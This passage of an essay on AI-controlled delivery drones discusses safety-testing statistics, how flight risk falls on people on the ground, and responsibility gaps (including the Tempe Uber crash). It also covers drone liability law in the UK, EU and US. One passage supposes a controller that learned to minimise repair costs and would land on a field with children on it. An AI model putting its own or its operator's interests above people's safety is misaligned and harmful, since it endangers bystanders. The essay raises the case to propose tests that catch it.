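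A company that meets the standard can also fail the test. A fleet with exactly the permitted rate would cause an average of three deaths in 12 million hours, so it has only a 5% chance of causing none and passing. A fleet ten times safer would pass about 74% of the time. If one person dies during the count, the company needs about 19 million hours in total to reach the same conclusion.

Counting crashes instead of deaths is much faster. By the same rule, 30,000 hours without a crash support a crash rate below 0.0001 an hour. The formula can convert this into a death rate, but the result depends on the other four inputs. If the company assumes that half of hits are fatal when all of them are, the real death rate is twice the estimate, however many hours the company has flown.

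The rule of three also treats each flight hour as a separate test under similar conditions. A million hours in the Arizona sun provide little evidence about flying in Oregon rain. The problem is worse for faults that affect a whole fleet. If a fault appears only when a navigation satellite sends a certain faulty message, 1,000 drones that receive the message together count as one test of the software.

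### Software updates during the count

Developers are likely to update an AI controller many times during 12 million hours of flying. Hours flown before an update may not be good evidence of how safe the controller is after it. At Pendleton, the earlier hours would have been misleading because the update had made the drones more vulnerable to rain.

The strictest rule would restart the count of flight hours after every update. With monthly updates, a company would need to fly 12 million hours a month, which would take about 16,400 drones in the air day and night. This rule could make people on the ground less safe, because a company close to finishing its count would have a reason to delay a safety fix.

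It is more practical to repeat only the tests that an update might affect and keep the rest of the evidence. After a change to the lidar software, the company would retest the drone in rain, dust and fog, but it could keep its evidence about the strength of the propellers. Amazon found in the Phoenix area that dust could interfere with sensor readings. The FAA approved changes to the altitude sensing on Amazon's drone in March 2025, before deliveries resumed.

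It is hard to know what an update affects, because retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in situations that the new training data didn't cover. A company could update the AI controller without changing a simple safety monitor of the kind used in runtime assurance. Evidence about the monitor would then remain valid for the dangers that the monitor covers.

Releasing the update in stages reduces the harm if the company misses a fault. If 10 of the 1,000 drones receive it first, a fault that brings them all down causes 0.025 expected deaths instead of 2.5. But this helps only if those 10 drones encounter the conditions that trigger the fault before the others get the update. Two weeks of dry weather would not have revealed the Pendleton fault. Amazon discovered it at a closed test range, where a falling drone is much less likely to hit someone than above a town.

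### People who did not agree to the risk

The Huntington Woods drone damaged Logan Coomes's garage while delivering shampoo to his neighbour, Jim Brennan. Coomes asked what would have happened on a summer night, with children and dogs in the garden. Someone who orders by drone accepts at least some of the risk in return for a quick delivery, but the neighbours bear much the same risk and may get nothing in return.

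Requiring consent from everyone under a route would be impractical, since a company can't ask them all and a single refusal would stop the flight. The same requirement would ground rescue helicopters. People already expose one another to danger without asking, for example by driving. One defence of driving is that nearly everyone both benefits from roads and adds to the danger. A similar defence could apply to drones if most households used them and the flights were spread fairly evenly.

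An average can hide large differences in risk between a town's residents. In the worked example, a million flight hours a year are expected to cause 0.25 deaths. Spread evenly over a million residents, that is an annual risk of one in four million for each of them. But flights are concentrated around the depot that drones fly to and from. If half of the expected deaths are among the 10,000 people who live near it, each of them has an annual risk of one in 80,000, which is 50 times the average.

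Safer routing can make the risk more unequal. Sending every drone over the least populated district reduces total deaths, but the few people who live there then bear nearly all of the risk. An authority could allow such a route but limit the annual risk to any one household. When a district reached the limit, the company would have to vary its routes, use a safer drone or fly less. This would reduce efficiency, and might cause more deaths if the alternative routes crossed busier districts. A moderate increase in total deaths may be acceptable if it spares one neighbourhood a much higher risk, but a large increase would be hard to justify to the additional people who would die.

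Whether people on the ground have reason to accept a flight also depends on its purpose. Anyone under the route may one day need a defibrillator, so even people who never order a parcel have a reason to accept emergency flights. They have much less reason to accept frequent flights carrying shampoo. According to IBTimes UK's *'Worse Than Leaf Blowers'*, some residents of Hazel Park, Michigan, reported drones over their neighbourhoods dozens of times a day, and people online asked why everyone should listen to the noise whenever a neighbour gets a package. Compensation after an accident can pay for a roof, but it doesn't amount to prior consent. Public decisions about depots and flight numbers would give such residents a say, though not an individual veto.

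### A forced landing between a road and a playing field

Sometimes the choice of who bears the risk comes down to a few seconds. A drone has lost a motor above a town, and it can reach only a busy road or a playing field. Twenty children are spread across the field's 5,000 square metres. With the earlier area struck and chance that a hit kills, and with nobody sheltered:

expected deaths on the field = (20 / 5,000) × 10 × 0.5 = 0.02

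The people on the road have car roofs above them, but the drone could make a driver swerve. Assume that it causes a serious collision one time in ten, and that such a collision kills 0.05 people on average:

expected deaths on the road = 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005

On these invented figures, the road is four times safer than the field when the children are there. If the field is empty, it is clearly the better choice. When the AI controller can't tell, it should choose the field only if the chance that the children are there is below 25%, because 0.25 × 0.02 equals 0.005, the figure for the road. The choice therefore depends on how well the drone can detect people and whether its software accounts for the time of day. A siren like the one on Manna's drone would also help the children more than the drivers, since children can look up and run.

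If a drone is already falling towards the occupied field, turning it towards the road endangers drivers who would otherwise have been safe. Many people think it is worse to redirect a danger than to leave it on its course. But the company put the drone above both groups, so it is responsible for the danger whichever way the drone goes. Its engineers also have to write the rule before anyone knows who will be where. Since most people are sometimes on a road and sometimes in a park, they have a reason to prefer the rule with fewer expected deaths. This reason is weaker for children who play on the same field every afternoon.

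The company's interests should not affect where the drone lands. Grass is softer than asphalt, so a controller that learned to minimise repair costs might choose a grass field even with children on it. An authority could check for this by testing the controller in simulated landings where the safest site for the drone is not the safest for people.

A remote pilot might have information the software lacks, such as the date of a school sports day. But a pilot with five seconds' warning, as in Balbriggan, could hardly use it. The company could use it before take-off by choosing a route that always keeps an empty landing site within reach and cancelling the flight if an event fills one of those sites.

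## Whether anyone is to blame for an AI controller's mistake

When a drone flown by a person injures someone, the pilot is the obvious person to ask about it. If an AI controller was flying the drone, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Blame here means the moral judgement that someone did wrong and deserves resentment for it. This is separate from legal liability, since a court can order a company to pay damages even if nobody did wrong.

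### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that the usual division of responsibility between users and manufacturers fails for machines that learn, because nobody can predict what they will do. Manufacturers of ordinary machines tell users what to expect, which gives users control. If someone burns down a house with a normal candle, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

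Matthias's main example is a Mars rover. In the first version, a technician steers it from Earth by a radio signal that takes 20 minutes to arrive. The rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm, and Matthias thinks nobody is responsible. He then imagines a rover that steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its path. If this rover falls into a hole, the technician can point out that he gave no command. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover's decision depended on what it had recorded on Mars.

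Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about armed aircraft with advanced AI. He considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and found a problem with blaming each of them. Applied to drones in general, the combined argument is:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they controlled what caused it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody controls or foresees the particular act of a learned controller.
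3. It makes no sense to blame the controller.
4. So when a learned controller causes harm, there is nobody it is fair to blame.

The first premise is too strong. A driver who never checks the tyres may never have thought about the danger and has no control over the car once a tyre bursts, but most people would still blame the driver for the crash. A more plausible premise is that the person must have had a fair chance, at some point, to recognise the danger and prevent it. The second premise then has to cover everyone who designed, tested or approved the drone, as well as anyone watching the flight.

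Matthias's argument is strongest for a machine that keeps learning while in use, because its behaviour then depends on events after it leaves the factory. The argument is weaker for racing controllers such as Swift and MonoRace, which learned during training and then flew with a fixed network. Engineers can test such a network thousands of times before a flight. They still can't list everything it will do, but they choose which conditions to test and whether to release it.

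For the third premise, Sparrow argues that we can hold a machine responsible only if we can punish it, and can punish it only if it can suffer. Engineers can retrain a controller after an accident, but that is repair, not punishment. The premise seems to hold for controllers like MonoRace's small steering network even if blame can simply be a demand for remorse, without punishment. Remorse requires understanding that one has done wrong, and there is no reason to think this network understands anything of the kind.

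### Blame for taking a risk

People can be to blame for releasing a dangerous machine even if they couldn't predict exactly what it would do. Schieman, writing about autonomous weapons, grants that people who let lethal robots loose are in an obvious sense responsible for what the robots do.

Sparrow considers a version of this reply based on artillery. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells may miss, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts that the same could apply to an autonomous weapon if "autonomous" only meant unpredictable. But he means machines that choose targets for their own reasons, so an officer's orders influence what they do without determining it. He compares them to child soldiers, who can decide enough for themselves that their commanders don't fully control them, but are too young to be responsible.

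The comparison with a child seems to support the view that someone is to blame. Most people would blame an adult who gave a child a gun, and the child's lack of responsibility makes the adult's decision worse. Sparrow also says that existing autonomous weapons are still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. A controller that steers a parcel to a garden has no values of its own to act on, so it is more like those weapons than like a child.

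Another objection, from Matthias, is that statistics don't answer the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't make a mistake. But a manager can learn a lot about a fleet from statistics. If each flight has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring someone, a company that makes 100,000 flights a year has about a 63% chance of causing at least one such injury in ten years. The manager can therefore foresee that someone will probably be hurt, though not who or when.

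This reply makes the manager responsible for accepting the risk, which may have been reasonable. Suppose two managers approve identical fleets after the same careful tests, and only one fleet injures someone. It is hard to see why the manager of that fleet deserves more blame than the other, since they made the same decision with the same information. If the decision was reasonable, neither deserves blame, and nobody is to blame for the injury. The reply therefore identifies someone to blame only when someone took an unreasonable risk, for example by skipping a test or ignoring its results.

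### Managers and large crews

Another reply is that some people answer for accidents because of their role. ASTM defines accountability as the obligation to answer for an action, and thinks only people and their organisations can be accountable. An airline that hires another company to maintain its aircraft remains accountable for making sure the work was done properly. ASTM suggests that operating organisations should likewise remain accountable for decisions they delegate to software.

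This gives the victim someone to question, but having to answer for an accident isn't the same as being to blame for it. A government minister may resign over an official's mistake that she had no way of knowing about, and few people would think she had done wrong. Sparrow worries that blaming the commanding officer could mean punishing someone for events outside their control.

A drone company's safety manager might reasonably agree to take the blame for an AI controller's mistakes as part of her paid job. But this is fair only if she also gets the test results and has the power to ground the fleet, because otherwise the company is just choosing a scapegoat in advance.

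Finding one person to blame is often hard even when no AI is involved. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a product that it becomes unclear who is responsible for its failure. At Nogales, for example, the pilot, the instructor, the manufacturer and CBP all contributed to the crash.

A defender of the responsibility gap can answer that each of these parties did something wrong, so blame was shared, whereas a learned controller can cause harm even when everyone has done their job well. This is true, but Matthias's first rover shows that a machine with a human pilot can too, if the pilot has a slow link and a poor view. Replacing the pilot may still make blameless accidents more common, which matters to Sparrow. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some deaths in war, but objects to weapons that typically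 cause such deaths.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish worries about the opposite problem, that people will blame someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer rejected the sensor readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning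 came back.

News reports focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the fact that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also criticises how authorities certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot is considered to have failed.

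Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects operators to become moral crumple zones mainly after accidents that get a lot of publicity before anyone has examined the design.

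### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h). A safety driver sat at the wheel and was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the seconds before the crash.

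| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving normally | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman, then keeps changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other" | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Still hasn't predicted her path correctly | Still looking down, though an attentive driver could now see the woman |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent but holds back the brakes for one second, to avoid reacting to false alarms | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
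| 0.2 | Doesn't brake hard, because its design rules this out if it can't prevent the crash | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Still driving | Starts to steer away |

The driver's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

Uber had also made the crash more likely. Its software could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, although its safety drivers regularly saw people do so. Uber had also switched off the car's original emergency braking because that system and Uber's own interfered with each other. Volvo, which built the car, later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the original braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three.

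About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the staff in each car from two people to one. It had cameras facing the drivers but rarely checked the recordings. When it did, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in less than a year. The company therefore knew that some drivers were not watching the road, and left them alone in cars that depended on their attention.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture, the woman's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, so its list doesn't rank them by moral fault. But Elish reports that within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver might face charges.

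Uber suspended the driver and laid her off after closing its Tempe operation in May 2018. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. They charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber stopped testing the day after the crash and lost its permission to test in Arizona. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and the cars' original emergency braking switched on.

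The driver is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she had only one car to watch and could probably have prevented the death. It is fair to blame her for watching a show, even though people are generally poor at monitoring software that rarely fails. But her fault doesn't reduce Uber's, because blame isn't a fixed amount to divide between them. Uber also had far longer to correct its mistakes, months rather than seconds. It was unfair that only she faced criminal charges.

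### One cyclist, three arrangements

Suppose a delivery drone is descending to a drop-off point beside a cycle path late on an October afternoon, with low sun shining into its camera. A cyclist comes out from behind a hedge, and four seconds later the drone hits him and breaks his collarbone. The company's safety manager had approved afternoon deliveries there even though she had read test results showing that people are hard to see on this camera in low sun.

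**A remote pilot is flying.** The pilot can see the camera picture, including the glare. The pilot needs 1.5 seconds to recognise the cyclist and react, the command takes half a second to arrive, and the drone needs one second to stop. The total is three seconds, so a pilot who sees the cyclist immediately can prevent the collision. A pilot who was looking at a phone can fairly be blamed.

If the glare hid the cyclist, the pilot couldn't have reacted in time but knew the view was poor. The pilot could have waited higher up or cancelled the delivery, and is to blame for descending without being able to see. Blaming the pilot would be less fair if the company punished pilots for cancelling. The manager made a questionable decision, but she could reasonably expect a pilot to stop when the picture was bad.

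A supervisor is watching 20 drones when the AI controller of one fails to detect a cyclist, so it sends no alert. The supervisor could stop the drone but doesn't know that anything is wrong. If they divide their attention evenly, they have a one-in-twenty chance of looking at this drone when the cyclist appears. Blaming the supervisor for the cyclist's injury would make them a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

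Suppose the supervisor was watching a film, like the driver in Tempe. That would be wrong, and the company could fairly discipline them. But an attentive supervisor would probably not have noticed the cyclist in time either, so it is much harder to blame this one for the broken collarbone. The manager is more to blame than in the first case, because she knew about the camera and relied on an override that nobody was likely to use in time.

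**The flight is autonomous.** Nobody could have acted during the descent, so any blame has to be for earlier decisions. The manager knew that the camera worked badly in low sun and that no person would be there to compensate. She could have moved the drop-off point or stopped deliveries an hour earlier. She is clearly to blame, and so are any executives who pressed her to approve the flights. There is therefore no responsibility gap, even though nobody could have foreseen this particular collision.

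The answer changes if the manager didn't have the test results. If the supplier hid them, the supplier's staff are to blame. If nobody tested the camera in low sun, whoever should have thought of such an ordinary condition is to blame. But suppose the supplier did test it in low sun and it worked well, the manager asked sensible questions, and the controller missed the cyclist because of a rare combination of glare, wet ground and the pattern on his jacket. Then everyone acted reasonably, and there is a real responsibility gap.

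### Whether a gap is acceptable

A gap of this kind may be worth accepting if AI controllers hurt fewer people. Suppose that remote pilots in a city would injure ten cyclists a year, six of them through carelessness, and that AI controllers would injure four, with nobody to blame for any of the injuries. Keeping the pilots would mean six more injured people each year, and it would be hard to justify that to them by saying that they would usually have someone to blame.

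The four people who are still injured would need compensation, since otherwise they would bear the losses from a system that makes everyone else's deliveries cheaper. Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, and he accepts that it may choose to use a risky technology because the benefits outweigh the risks. But he thinks a widening responsibility gap would threaten the consistency of society's moral rules.

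Money also doesn't replace everything that blame provides. Sparrow argues that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why. An injured cyclist may want to know this too. Even if nobody did wrong, the company can release the flight data, explain what failed and apologise.

The prospect of blame also gives people a reason to be careful. A company that could dismiss every accident as nobody's fault would have less reason to look for the cause. Even if that excuse is accepted for a first accident, it shouldn't be accepted for a second with the same cause. Once the first accident has shown that the controller can miss a cyclist on wet ground, whoever decides to keep flying there without changes does so knowingly. If the company never investigated the first accident, its managers are to blame for not finding out.

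## Who is legally answerable and who pays

A cyclist whose collarbone is broken by a delivery drone may have a right to compensation even if nobody is to blame. People often use "responsibility" to cover four separate legal questions: who must keep a flight safe, who compensates an injured person, whom the state can prosecute, and who can find out what happened. The answer to each can be a different person or company. For example, a leasing firm that had no part in the flight could owe the cyclist money, while the manufacturer faces no claim even though it holds the only data that could explain the crash.

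### Safety duties once the pilot has gone

For autonomous flights in the UK, the Law Commission wants responsibility to move mainly to the operating organisation. Under Recommendation 25, the organisation would have to choose a drone for delivery flights that can carry out the pilot's in-flight duties. Checks before take-off need no new law, because the organisation must already allocate them and remains legally responsible for making sure that an employee, a ground handler or a piece of equipment carries them out.

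Passenger flights are harder to plan for. Under the Commission's proposals, the remote pilot of an air taxi would have much the same legal responsibilities as an airline captain. These include making sure that luggage is secure and passengers wear seat belts, and refusing to carry someone dangerously drunk. If the air taxi has no remote pilot, someone else has to take on these responsibilities.

The Commission considered giving these duties to the operating organisation, to cabin and ground crew, or to a "flight supervisor". The flight supervisor would be legally responsible for pre-flight checks, safety briefings, seat belts and accident reports, but could not intervene in the flight. The supervisors that air-taxi companies plan to use could intervene, and they count as remote pilots in UK law.

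The Commission made no formal recommendation because nobody yet knows which safety duties autonomous passenger flights will need. It broadly preferred to make the organisation legally responsible for the whole operation and let it delegate practical tasks, for example to a flight supervisor. That seems right because, although a supervisor can check seat belts, holding them legally responsible for the flight itself would recreate the moral crumple zone.

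Under EU Regulation 2019/947, which the UK kept in its own law after Brexit, the remote pilot must be sober and competent, check that the drone is in a safe condition, keep to the flight's permitted limits and break off a flight that becomes dangerous. For an autonomous flight, the organisation must allocate these duties. EU law still has this requirement, but Recommendation 25 would replace it in the UK.

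### The American proposal

Under the existing US rules for small drones, a certified remote pilot is directly responsible for each flight. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would make the company responsible instead. The company would hold the permit or certificate and appoint an operations supervisor, who would be responsible for the safety and security of all its flights. Flight coordinators would oversee individual drones. Neither the supervisor nor the coordinators would need an FAA pilot's certificate.

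Today the FAA can suspend a remote pilot's certificate after a violation. A flight coordinator would have no certificate to suspend, so the FAA would have to act mainly against the company, which also decides how many drones each coordinator watches and when to update the software. The disadvantage is that the FAA would no longer test each person's knowledge, so the public would depend more on the company's own training.

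The proposed Part 108 would also move some of the duty to avoid collisions to the pilots of crewed aircraft. An aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to a drone, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Exceptions would cover aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, and flights over the most densely populated areas. A rescue helicopter landing on a road might not qualify for either exception.

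The final rule was still unpublished in early December 2026. It had been under White House review since 10 July, and the legal deadline was 7 December, 16 months after the proposal. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, blamed the delay partly on concern about tying the rules to one technology. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* also quotes him as saying that what was already public was "very much what's coming", so the new roles will probably remain in the final rule. Until it takes effect, companies need case-by-case approval for most flights beyond the pilot's sight.

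### Who can face prosecution

In the UK, breaking an aviation safety requirement can be a crime under article 265 of the Air Navigation Order 2016. Prosecutions are rare, but the Law Commission recommends reforming the article because it is needlessly complicated, its defences are unclear and it can produce results that are hard to justify.

Removing the pilot changes what a prosecutor would have to prove. A pilot who descended towards the cycle path without being able to see it might have broken the duty to stop a dangerous flight. If the flight were autonomous and Recommendation 25 were law, the case would be against the organisation for using an unsuitable drone. The prosecutor would need evidence of what the drone could do, which usually means the manufacturer's test results. If the cyclist had died, the organisation could also face a corporate manslaughter charge, but only if its senior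 managers played a substantial part in a gross failure.

A hacker who steered the drone into the cyclist would not be guilty of hijacking, because that offence currently covers only people on board who use force or threats. Other offences might apply. The Commission wants hijacking to include people elsewhere who seize an aircraft by technological means. In the EU, member states set their own penalties for breaking the drone rules.

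### The cyclist's claim in the UK

Suppose the drone was flying autonomously and its manufacturer had updated its person-detection software three weeks before the accident. The UK cyclist can rely on section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982, which makes an aircraft's owner strictly liable for injuries and damage on the ground. This means he has to prove that the drone, or something that fell from it, injured him, but not that anyone was careless.

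Leloudas and Bulut describe the owner's liability as unlimited and close to absolute in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Strict Product Liability in the UK*. The owner is liable even if a terrorist attack or a hacker caused the accident, though a court can reduce the award if the cyclist's own carelessness contributed to it. The Law Commission expects this system to keep working for drones. The cyclist's claim is therefore about equally strong whether a person or an AI controller was flying the drone.

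A claimant has to find out who owns the drone. UK drone registration identifies the operating organisation, which may have leased the drone from someone else. If the organisation leased it for more than 14 days without a crew, the organisation is liable instead of the owner. On a shorter lease, the owner pays despite having no control over the flight.

Leloudas and Bulut object that this system compensates the victim without examining the product. The owner can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but can't use strict product liability to do so, and the sales contract may limit the manufacturer's liability. The owner may therefore bear the cost of an accident caused by a bad detector.

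They believe that product failures are now the main cause of drone accidents. Of 54 drone events that UK investigators recorded in 2024, 14 were system or component failures and 12 were lost data links, together 48% of the total. Another 24 were losses of control in flight. These figures don't fully support the claim, because a hill or interference can break a link without any defect in the drone, and the loss-of-control category includes both technical faults and human mistakes. A large delivery company can also protect itself by negotiating a better contract, though a small firm buying a mass-market drone probably can't.

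The cyclist can sue the manufacturer as well, under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act also imposes strict liability, but he has to prove that the product was defective, and the software update causes two problems:

- **It may not be a product.** The Act covers goods and electricity. It clearly covers software built into a drone, but English courts haven't decided whether it covers an update sent later. In a case under other laws, a court treated a computer disk as goods but not a program supplied without one. The EU's highest court later accepted in a different context that a sale of goods can include downloaded software.
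- **It came too late.** A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. The drone left the factory before anyone wrote the update.

The Law Commission agrees that product liability needs review because of AI and automation, and began a separate project on it in 2025. Product liability law is also about to differ within the UK. Northern Ireland has to implement the EU's new rules by 9 December 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*.

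### The same claim in the EU

The cyclist's claim against the delivery company depends on national law. In Germany and France, for example, the company would be strictly liable for injuries on the ground. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) governs his claim against the manufacturer and closes both gaps in the British Act.

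The directive defines software as a product, so the update counts as one. If another firm wrote the faulty software for the manufacturer, both firms can be liable, and the cyclist can claim the full amount from either. A company that develops products for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. A delivery company that designs its own drones, as Amazon does, could be liable both for flying the drone and for making it.

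The manufacturer also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after delivery if the cause was software or an update under its control, or its failure to provide an update needed for safety. It can't use a contract to limit what it owes the cyclist. He normally has three years to start his claim from when he knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable.

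In the EU, a courier can also claim the value of his bicycle from the drone's manufacturer unless he uses it only for work. British product law excludes property that its owner uses mainly for business, so a courier who also rides his work bicycle on Sundays could recover its value in the EU but not in the UK.

One defence may still defeat the cyclist's claim. The manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Its own ignorance is no excuse if researchers elsewhere knew enough to discover it. If the detector failed because of a rare combination of glare, wet ground and the pattern on the cyclist's jacket, the manufacturer will say that nobody could have discovered this defect. The cyclist will reply that engineers have long known that glare confuses cameras. The result depends on whether the court describes the defect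 as that specific combination or, more generally, as a weakness to glare.

If a controller learns something dangerous after delivery, a court could well reject the timing defence, because the directive's exceptions to that defence mention software within the manufacturer's control, and the controller is still software. Leloudas and Bulut think that a manufacturer that supplied every necessary safety update might still avoid liability, because the exceptions don't mention learning. A court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when it decides whether the product is defective.

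The directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so the older rules will apply to many drones for years. EU countries also have to write it into their own laws. Hungary did so in December 2025, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Croatia and Lithuania had followed by September 2026, according to Baird (2026). Twelve of the other 24 countries had draft laws. *EU Product Liability Directive*, by the law firm Reed Smith, reports no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

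This delay matters to the cyclist because a private person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company. If he is injured in Spain before Spain changes its law, the court will apply the existing Spanish rules, though it must interpret them in line with the directive as far as it can.

### The same claim in the United States

Part 108 is a safety rule, so compensation would still depend mainly on state law. In most states, the cyclist has to prove that someone was careless or that the drone was defective. If everyone acted reasonably and the drone had no defect, he bears the loss. A minority of states make aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground, as the UK does.

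In a negligence claim, his best evidence would be that the company's safety manager had read the poor test results for low sun and approved the flights anyway. A company is normally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, so he doesn't need to sue the manager personally. If a flight coordinator was watching 20 drones and received no alert, he would have a stronger case if he argued that the company assigned too many drones to one person, rather than that the coordinator was inattentive.

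Without the test results, the injured cyclist could ask the court to infer carelessness from the accident itself, since drones don't normally fly into cyclists when companies take proper care. The company could answer that even a well-tested AI controller sometimes misses a person. It would be harder to defend a human pilot who flew into someone in plain view that way, so replacing the pilot may make negligence harder to prove.

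In Virginia, a negligence claim usually fails completely if the injured person's own carelessness contributed to the accident. A cyclist who was looking at his phone might receive nothing there, while a British court would only reduce his award.

Under American strict product liability, the cyclist has to prove that the drone was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Leloudas and Bulut explain that, to decide whether a design is defective, most states compare its risks with the cost and usefulness of a reasonable alternative. For example, a heat-sensing camera might add $150 to the cost of each of 10,000 drones, or $1.5 million in total. If the cameras would prevent 30 injuries costing an average of $100,000 each, they would save $3 million, so the design without them is probably defective. If they would prevent only 10 injuries, they would save $1 million, which is less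 than they cost, and the cyclist could lose his case even though his injury is the same.

The right comparison for an AI controller is also disputed. If remote pilots would injure ten cyclists a year, a controller that injures four is safer than the pilots, but it may seem defective if another company's controller injures only two. The legal scholar Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, whom Leloudas and Bulut discuss, prefers to compare one algorithm with another, because people expect software to be safer than the humans it replaces.

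Leloudas and Bulut doubt that this works when the same software can give different results from the same data. But engineers could run both controllers through thousands of simulated deliveries and compare their injury rates, even if individual flights vary. It would be harder to show that the better controller would have avoided this particular cyclist.

### When the manufacturer's data decides the case

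The claims differ most in how much the cyclist needs to know about the inside of the drone.

| Claim | What he has to prove | Role of the manufacturer's data |
|---|---|---|
| UK, against the owner | The drone injured him | Almost none |
| UK, against the manufacturer | A defect, present when the manufacturer supplied the product, injured him | Usually decisive |
| EU, against the manufacturer | A defect injured him, though the court may presume part of this | Often decisive, but withholding it can help him |
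| US, for negligence | Someone's carelessness injured him | Decisive if the carelessness was in design or testing |
| US, for a defective design | A reasonable alternative would have been safer | Usually decisive |

Suppose the flight log could show one of three causes. The manufacturer is probably at fault if the software detected the cyclist but dismissed him as a false alarm, or if the update had made the detector less sensitive. The delivery company is probably at fault if the lens was dirty because the company had skipped its cleaning. A witness on the cycle path could not tell which of these had happened, because the accident would look the same in each case.

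The European Union has a procedure for this problem:

1. The cyclist presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, such as medical records, witness statements and the position of the sun.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. It can protect trade secrets and can require the manufacturer to present the data in an understandable form.
3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the drone was defective.
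4. If the manufacturer discloses the data but the case is still too technical for the cyclist to prove, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided that he shows that what it presumes is likely.
5. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

Faegre Drinker reports that an organisation representing businesses has asked the European Commission for guidance on interpreting the presumptions. The request is understandable, because a company may find it hard to prove that a neural network was not defective. But the company chose the network and has the test results, so it is better able to give an explanation than the cyclist is.

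The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, so if the drone kept no record, there may be nothing to disclose. The Law Commission wants flight recorders on autonomous drones, which would help, and wants air taxis to be able to record accidents whether or not they have a remote pilot. None of its 38 recommendations requires a recorder on a remotely piloted delivery drone, even if its pilot is supervising 90 others. This is a serious gap, because such a pilot may not have seen the accident and so can't make up for the missing record.

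In American courts, the cyclist's lawyers can demand documents and question the manufacturer's engineers under oath before trial, and a court can penalise a company for destroying evidence. But experts who can analyse the software may charge more than the damages for a broken collarbone. A right to the data is much more useful after a death or when many victims share the cost.

Official investigators could find the cause at no cost to him. A broken collarbone counts as a serious injury under the international definition, so the accident should reach the UK's investigators, though one that caused only a bad bruise might not. They investigate to prevent accidents, not to decide who pays. US law bars courts from using the NTSB's conclusion about probable cause in a claim for damages, but its factual findings can be evidence. In England, the Court of Appeal decided in *Rogers v Hoyle* in 2014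 that courts may consider an official accident report.

### What insurance covers

A bankrupt company can pay little of what it owes, even if its liability is unlimited, so UK and EU rules require commercial drone companies to carry insurance against injuring others. The minimum cover for any aircraft lighter than 500 kg is 750,000 special drawing rights (a unit of account used by the International Monetary Fund) per accident, or about $1 million. This would easily cover a claim for a broken collarbone, but might not cover a motorway pile-up caused by a drone.

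Weight is a crude measure of that danger, because a light drone over a crowded city can do more harm than a heavy one over farmland. People who responded to the Law Commission's consultation thought insurance should reflect the overall risk. The Commission wants the government's review of drone insurance to cover this, along with flights in which one pilot supervises several drones, access to accident data and the risk of war.

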